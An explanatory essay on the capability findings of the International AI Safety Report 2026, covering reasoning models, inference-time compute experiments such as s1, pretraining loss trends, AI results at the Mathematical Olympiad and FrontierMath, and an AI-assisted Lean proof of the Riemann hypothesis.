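# Capability findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026

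## What the Report is and how it describes AI capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (the Report) is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published it on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit on AI in India. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the Report. The first full edition in the series (the 2025 Report) came out in January 2025.

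### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where attending governments agreed to support a shared evidence base on advanced AI. An interim report followed in May 2024, then the 2025 Report. According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the UK Government commissioned the Report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. But the writers had full discretion over the content.

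A team of more than 30 people wrote the text under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The publicity's figure of over 100 experts also includes an advisory panel of government nominees. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies that make many of the leading systems commented on a text about their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

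The publicity also refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on the chair's website, gives the exact count as 29 nations plus the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. A year earlier, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries. Of those countries, only the United States is missing from the 2026 list. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and having a nominee on the panel does not mean a government endorses the Report.

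The Report aims to inform governments, not to recommend policy. Governments face what it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may allow harm to occur first.

The 2026 Report uses evidence from before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of it is at least a year old. Important results can appear soon after the cut-off, as they did with the previous edition. Work on the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its new model o3, which beat every previous model on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front conceding that one of these results was a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach.

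### The terms

General-purpose AI includes the models behind chatbots, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as image and video generators. Bengio and colleagues also count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. They distinguish models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

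A *reasoning system* is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil and a candle before giving the correct answer, a coffee bean.

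*Inference-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while answering, as opposed to the power developers use to train it. Letting the same model write ten pages of working on a maths problem instead of one raises inference-time compute without changing the model.

An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human help. Manus, a popular agent, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online. *Scaffolding* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and working loop. A very simple example is a calculator that the model can use for arithmetic.

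A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems, and a system's score is the share it solves. A well-known weakness of benchmarks is *data contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If the model repeats those answers from memory, its score will overstate its ability.

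An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which researchers estimate that the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the agent runs. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The Report uses the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between performance in tests and performance in real use. For example, an agent may write working code that a person must still tidy up before a project can use it.

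### From the 2025 Report to the findings of 2026

The 2025 Report described systems that could help programmers with small and medium-sized jobs and solve textbook maths and science problems up to graduate level. Agents could complete tasks of low to medium complexity but tended to fail when a task needed many steps.

Nine months later the series issued its first Key Update, a shorter report between full editions. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that models had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level and more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified, up from about 40% in late 2024. Agents had reached a 50% success rate on some coding tasks that take a person over two hours, though success on realistic workplace tasks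 remained low.

The main finding of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is that AI capabilities kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions. Leading models scored over 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on a graduate-level science test. AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, though the press release gives the figure as "multiple hours".

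Bengio and colleagues attribute earlier progress largely to bigger models and more training data. In 2025, more of the progress came from what developers do after the initial training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, though bigger training runs still helped.

The Report makes more modest claims about science. Under high-level human guidance, AI systems have designed new proteins that a laboratory later validated, and others have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. Bengio and colleagues add that such advances often owe less to the power of the latest model than to how researchers build it into a larger system.

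### What most experts agree AI can and cannot do

The Report summarizes its view of capabilities in a table with two halves, each opening with the words "most experts agree". The rows below paraphrase that table and pair each item with the closest one from a similar list in the 2025 Report.

| | The Report, February 2026 | Nearest line in the 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Can | Hold a fluent conversation in many languages | The same |
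| Can | Write and debug code for narrow, clearly defined software tasks | Help programmers and carry out small to medium-sized software tasks |
| Can | Create highly realistic images and short video clips | Create images that are hard to tell from real photographs |
| Can | Solve well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level | Solve textbook maths and science problems at up to graduate level |
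| Can | Contribute to research, for instance with literature reviews and data analysis | Find and summarise information from many sources |
| Cannot | Carry out multi-day projects independently | Carry out long projects independently, such as multi-day programming or research |
| Cannot | Write text without false statements with very high reliability | Avoid false statements consistently |
| Cannot | Do useful robotic tasks such as housework | The same |
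| Cannot | Solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning | None |
| Cannot | Perform as well in languages with a much smaller digital presence as in English | None |

All three of the original "cannot" items remain nearly word for word after a year, and the Report adds two. The additions probably reflect a more detailed description of the systems' limits as the systems approached them, rather than a decline in ability, since models were hardly better at Amharic in 2024. The new item on novel insight and compositional reasoning (chaining many small steps, each of which depends on the ones before) is a little hard to reconcile with a gold medal at the Olympiad, where the problems are new every year.

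The table is hard to test because it sets no thresholds. It gives no number for "very high reliability" and no success rate for "multi-day projects", although elsewhere the Report attaches a success rate of 50% or 80% to several of its figures for the length of tasks agents can finish. The language item compares performance across languages, so a model could become excellent in Swahili and still fail it by being slightly better in English. Bengio and colleagues also cite no survey or head count for the phrase "most experts agree", which probably reflects their own and their reviewers' judgement.

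The "cannot" half is also harder to establish than the "can" half. One well-documented success is enough to show that a system can do something, but after any number of failures, a better prompt, better scaffolding or more inference-time compute might still have worked. Bengio and colleagues say of dangerous capabilities that results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a task. The same reasoning applies to harmless tasks, so the "cannot" half is best read as a record of what nobody had reliably got these systems to do by late 2025.

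### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged" throughout the Report. The term is also used in management research and goes back to a 2023 field experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. After a baseline task, the researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. On 18 realistic consulting tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 were significantly more productive. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the improvement in performance at up to 40%. When consultants used the model on a task beyond its abilities, their performance dropped by 19 percentage points on average.

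The image is of an irregular border between tasks AI does easily and tasks it does not. Two tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides, and a wrong answer can look as credible as a right one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to adoption in general, arguing that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

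The Report uses "jagged" in a slightly different sense from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who measured people working with an AI model and compared tasks that looked about equally hard. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to an AI system on its own, when it performs well on some difficult tasks but fails at some simpler ones. Their examples of simpler tasks are counting the objects in an image, working out how objects are arranged in space, and recovering from a basic error partway through a long task. "Simpler" here means simpler for a person, and there is no strong reason to expect the same tasks to be easier for a machine with a very different training history.

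The general claim that AI capabilities are jagged is almost impossible to refute, because a single embarrassing failure keeps it true however much the systems improve. The named examples are more useful for checking the finding, because each may turn out to be out of date.

### A snapshot without an agreed map

Bengio and colleagues describe existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They add that no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities exists, so policymakers have to combine evidence from various benchmarks and other sources. The lack of an agreed list of abilities also limits what readers can conclude from the ten-line table, because its rows were selected by knowledgeable people and a different team could reasonably have chosen ten others.

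The Key Updates were meant to keep the snapshot current, but none appears to have come out since February 2026. *First key update* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that was last revised on 1 June 2026, lists only two. The first came out on 15 October 2025. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November 2025, according to the department's *Second key update* (2025). The newest capability assessment in the series is therefore the Report itself.

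The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, has since taken up the subject. Its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 describes capabilities as growing too fast for current safeguards to keep up. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio added that capabilities are also outpacing scientific understanding.

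## Asking how much computing power a score took

The same model can get quite different scores on the same test, depending on how long it works on each question and how many attempts it makes. This matters more than it used to, since the Report attributes much of the progress of 2025 to later stages of training and more inference-time compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model's effective capabilities can change after its developers have finished it if someone gives it more computing power per answer.

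### How a model learns from checked answers

Pretraining, the initial stage of training, uses an enormous body of examples to teach a model to predict text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, sometimes by showing it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually reflects human preferences for chatbots, but a program can supply it for maths and code, in which case the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

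For example, the model might write eight solutions to a maths problem whose answer is 73. The solutions differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and three of them end in 73. A program compares each final answer with the answer key (for a coding task, it would run the code against a set of tests). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the text of the three successful solutions slightly more probable and that of the other five slightly less. Developers repeat this over a great many problems.

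Nobody has to write out a worked solution, so the method scales well. But the program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 73 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning system that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights. OpenAI had introduced a similar model, o1, without publishing its method. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek reached the level of o1 with reinforcement learning on millions of samples, over several stages of training. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) describes a variant called R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew longer and more accurate as the reinforcement learning went on. Rewarding correct answers was enough to lengthen the reasoning, because longer reasoning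 produced more correct answers.

So the two causes in the Report are hard to separate, because the later training makes the extra inference-time compute useful. R1 also gives limited evidence about how accuracy depends on compute. It learned to take more time on harder questions, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that R1's developers did not control how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it used on each one.

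### The s1 experiment

The Report illustrates inference-time compute with a chart from Muennighoff and colleagues, who did control how long the model reasoned. They wanted the simplest method that would make a model improve with longer reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and removed any that either of two existing models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and tended to need long solutions. Google's Gemini model wrote out the reasoning for each. About 54% of its answers were correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones too because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

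The s1 model is an ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on these examples. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* prices at a few tens of dollars. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain, while training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results. The model learned by imitating a stronger model, a technique called distillation, without any reinforcement learning.

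The researchers controlled the answering time with a method they call budget forcing. A reasoning system writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the reasoning, the researchers inserted that marker early, which forced the model to answer. To lengthen it, they blocked the marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

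The researchers tested s1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 79.8% | 71.5% |

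The best AIME score took about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem. Wu describes accuracy falling towards zero as the token limit becomes too short for the model to finish.

Bengio and colleagues write in their caption that more computing time "leads to substantially better results". That is correct over the whole curve, but the gain is small in the part where the model thinks for longer than it would have by itself. On AIME, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30 and could easily be luck. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was six questions out of 198. The improvement flattened out after the researchers had made the model continue six times.

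Wu argues that most of the curve comes from cutting answers short. When he imposed length limits on Qwen models that had never been trained on long reasoning, they produced the same rising curve. Any model will do better with 1,000 tokens than with 250 if it normally needs 800. Adding "Wait" had erratic effects. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% with zero, one or two "Wait"s.

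Wu worked alone and used the same 30 problems, so his results are noisy too, but his reading of the chart seems right. The chart mostly shows that a model does worse when it is interrupted. This is a weaker claim than saying that extra thinking takes a model beyond its normal best. R1-Zero is better evidence for the stronger claim, since it improved without anyone forcing it to stop early.

### What repeated attempts add

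Developers can also spend inference-time compute by having a model answer the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Ask it five times, independently, and the majority is right whenever three, four or five of the attempts are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

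(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which attempts succeed.) The score has risen from 60% to 68% without any change to the model. With 25 attempts it would be about 85%.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. They come from the same weights and the same wording of the question, so if the model misreads a question once, it will probably misread it again. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on two-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the others. Its average is still 60%. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises accuracy on the easier questions to 99%, but lowers it to 32% on the harder ones, where most attempts are wrong. The overall score falls slightly, to about 59%.

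In Wu's experiments, the four models he examined most closely gave the same answer after one "Wait" as before it between 70% and 99% of the time. The models could see their first attempt when they made the second, so fresh attempts would probably vary more. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen model answer each question 64 times from scratch and took the majority vote. It still scored lower than s1, though s1 also had the advantage of extra training.

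The scoring rule can matter more than the number of attempts. If a test counts a question as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, a model that has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt will score about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. That score is a fair measure if a program can pick out the correct attempt, as with code that comes with good tests, but it is little guide to the results for a user who asks once and cannot check the answer.

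To judge how much computing power a score took, a reader needs to know the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them and how much reasoning the model actually did. The reasoning setting a user selects is only a rough guide to that amount. In the experiments of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models wrote more when given a larger reasoning budget, but not necessarily in proportion, so the researchers plotted accuracy against the actual length. A single model can also have several legitimate scores if it uses more than one method, as the later s1.1 models do with budget forcing and majority voting, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

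### Where longer reasoning has helped

Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning systems can produce irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive chains of thought, in which case the extra computing power doesn't help. The s1 model, for example, went into loops when researchers too often stopped it from finishing.

The other limit is that most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. This is expected, because the training method needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for legal arguments or medical advice, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how far the gains will carry over to such fields.

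Later evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. All three rely heavily on maths and programming. The fourth showed no acceleration. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks that give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, but adds that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It also notes that more inference-time compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to attribute the faster progress to any one of them.

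### Initial training in 2026

A more direct check became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's overall loss is the average across all tokens in the test text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

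This number reflects almost nothing but initial training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Letting the model reason before it answers does not lower the loss either, according to the summary of Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The summary gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

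*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to loss data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The slow stretch supports the Report's account of 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a sharper comparison by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and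 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Better initial training thus accompanied a gain of 10 points over GPT-4o, while the methods behind o3 accompanied a gain of 22.

During the steep stretch in 2026, however, OpenAI's initial training also improved quickly, so the Report's emphasis on later training no longer describes all of the company's progress. Bengio and colleagues had allowed for this by writing that more computing power for initial training still helped.

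The factor of seven may not be reliable. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, though that would mainly affect the early points. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its initial training for two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 used two years of delayed research at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace may not last.

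Anthropic published a loss curve in December 2026, but it measures loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A falling loss also doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, well below outside estimates and below the level that Bengio and colleagues say the largest runs had probably passed by 2025. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs.

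## Judging the mathematics finding

The Report's best-known evidence of progress in mathematics comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's problems, just enough for a gold medal.

### How the olympiad awards a gold medal

Each country sends up to six students, who take two exams on consecutive days. Each exam has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Students have to write proofs, which are complete arguments that a claim must be true, so a correct final number earns little credit without the reasoning behind it.

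Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, a solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven. The leaders of the student's team mark it, and so do markers called coordinators, who work separately from the same marking scheme. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. Both AI systems solved the first five problems completely and got nothing for the sixth:

7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 0 = 35

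According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), three members of the British team had exactly the same marks, and all won gold.

A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad has no fixed pass mark. Normally, no more than half of the contestants win a medal, and gold, silver and bronze medals are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold therefore depends on the difficulty of the problems. The Olympiad's *Results* list a threshold of 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest since 2005.

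In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 26 students beat the AI score, five of them with full marks. That leaves 46 gold medallists with exactly 35 points, the same score as the two AI systems. Either system would have won silver with one point less, so it matters who marked the proofs.

### Who checked the two entries

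The two companies tested their systems under similar but not identical conditions.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Olympiad coordinators, using the same criteria as for students | Three former olympiad medallists |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper |
| Tools | None mentioned; the model worked in ordinary language from the official problem text | No internet, search engine or mathematical software |
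| Model | A version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training for proofs | An experimental general-purpose reasoning system |
| Public at the time? | No | No |

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes how Google's entry explored several possible solutions in parallel before it answered. Its developers also gave it a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad questions. Google's entry the previous year, which scored 28 points, one short of gold, had needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and then two to three days of computation.

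OpenAI's grading was less official, but the company posted the proofs online, where any mathematician could check them. The model did not attempt the sixth problem. Alex Wei, one of its developers, told Scientific American that he saw this as progress, because current chatbots often make up an answer when they don't have one. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said the new methods were not in GPT-5, the model OpenAI was about to release to the public.

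The Report's phrase "competition-like conditions" is fair for the problems and the time limit, but it can't cover computing power, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they used. The olympiad confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but did not review the system that produced them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, says the organisation cannot validate how much computing power was used, whether humans were involved, or whether the results are reproducible.

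Data contamination is a smaller worry here than in most mathematics tests. The regulations require new problems, and team leaders must tell the jury if they recognise one. The AIME school competition has no such rule. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) notes that eight of the 30 AIME problems in 2025 closely resembled problems already online.

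### The same result from public models

Huang and Yang also tested whether a gold medal required a secret model. Early results from MathArena, an independent evaluation project, suggested that it did. MathArena had each public model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the most promising one for human graders. GPT-5 did best with 38.1%, or 16 out of 42 points, while a bronze medal required 19. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.6% and Grok-4 got 21.4%.

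Huang and Yang kept the models and changed the procedure:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews and improves its own work. This gives it a second allowance of thinking, which it needs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens in the first step.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as an examiner, goes through the solution line by line and lists every problem. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
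4. In an optional step, the model checks the list and deletes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution and sends it back to the examiner.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the examiner five times. If the examiner missed a certain error 30% of the time and the five checks were independent, the error would pass all five 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% of the time. Checks by one model are not independent, but Huang and Yang found that the examiner seldom missed a critical error and that, when it did, a few more runs would very probably catch it.

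With this scaffolding, and without web access or code, each of the three models solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang call this 85.7%, which would fit 36 points out of 42, but five out of six is 83.3%. The problems might have been in the training data for GPT-5, which came out after the competition, but they could not have been in the training data for the other two models.

MathArena then tested the Gemini version on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang published their code. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. This is better evidence than the olympiad result because an outside group ran the test.

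Publicly available models were already close to olympiad gold in 2025, although the same models scored below bronze in a plain test. More inference-time compute is only part of the explanation, because the MathArena baseline also used 32 attempts per problem. The models also gained a lot from feedback on their mistakes, even though they produced that feedback themselves. But Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, so their result is weak evidence of what a user would get from asking once.

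### What an olympiad leaves out

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had only six problems, and their range of difficulty was poorly suited to measuring AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. No problem fell in between, so the exam could not show where the limit of AI systems' ability lay. On this view, which seems right, the gold medal was partly luck and gave observers little information about that year's progress.

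A better-spaced exam would still differ from research. Every olympiad problem has a known solution, which a strong student can find in an afternoon with school mathematics. The problems also leave out irrelevant details, which the Report notes can lower a model's accuracy. A researcher has to choose the question, often without knowing whether it has an answer.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Willison (2025), said that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI systems would have trouble with long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus called a prediction of world-class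 AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

Tests at the time gave the sceptics some support. Google paid Epoch AI to examine the public version of its gold-medal model. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that the model could be a helpful research assistant but showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. Bengio and colleagues therefore had reasonable grounds in late 2025 for saying that AI could not solve problems that need novel insight.

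### FrontierMath and its forecast

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, comes closer to research. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it, in four tiers ranging from hard undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that they don't end up in training data. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check.

The best models solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024. By the time of the Report, GPT-5 solved about 25%. A model can get credit for reaching the right number by a good guess or an unproved shortcut, which would earn very little at an olympiad. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to most of the problems, so its own scores are a little less reliable than its competitors' scores.

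Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast that covers the undergraduate-level problems but not the hardest tier. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The score was 25% in 2025, so the forecast implies a rise of roughly 15 points a year until 2027 and about seven a year after that.

The forecast soon looked slow. In December 2025, just after the Report's evidence cutoff, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the first three tiers, halfway from 25% to 55% in four months. The best AI systems have very probably passed 55% by now, but I infer this from the mathematical results AI systems have proved since. A benchmark score and a research result can come from different models using very different amounts of computing power.

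### Perfect scores in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is no longer a useful measure of AI systems' mathematical ability. Two Chinese systems got full marks at the 2026 competition in Shanghai, according to *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026), an AFP story published by ABC Color.

One was dots-note-3.0, from the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese). *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family and that RedNote plans to release it openly. Chen does not name the graders.

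The other came from Huawei, which took part at the organisers' invitation. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for the contest, with access to outside tools for algebra and drawing geometric figures. Students have no such tools, and neither did OpenAI's 2025 entry. Huawei's score therefore shows what a specialised system can do, while RedNote's is more relevant to the Report, which is about general-purpose AI.

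A year earlier, neither leading system could solve the sixth problem. After a score of 42 out of 42, the exam can no longer measure improvement, so evidence of further progress has to come from unsolved problems.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's remark, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

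It concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer further on. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any number x. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error is smaller than

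√x × ln x / (8π)

which comes to about 550 for one million. Anyone with a computer can confirm this particular case by counting. The difficulty was to prove that no number, however large, breaks the rule. Riemann's own version says that certain zeros of a function, now called the Riemann zeta function, all lie on a single line.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives the best account of who did what, summarising Alpöge's own description. Alpöge started in an easier setting, then steered the work towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge therefore chose the problem and much of the approach, and Claude contributed at least one step on which the proof depends.

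Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

Lean reduces a proof to steps small enough for a program to check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, or 2(m + n), which is even because it is twice a whole number. Lean accepts this proof only if each step follows from a definition, an axiom or something it has already checked. If a step is missing, it rejects the proof, however convincing the rest may look. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that this is far stricter than using another language model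 to assess the proof.

Two things could still go wrong. The checking program might contain a bug, so on the day after the announcement a group of independent mathematicians ran the proof through several different checkers and confirmed that every step was valid. The code might also prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps because of a badly worded definition. People have to rule that out themselves, but they only need to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, because the program checks the rest of the 17 million lines. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library, also endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the day after the announcement.

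The proof is correct, but nobody can read it. Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read and gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". By then it was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, and so far this one does that for hardly anyone.

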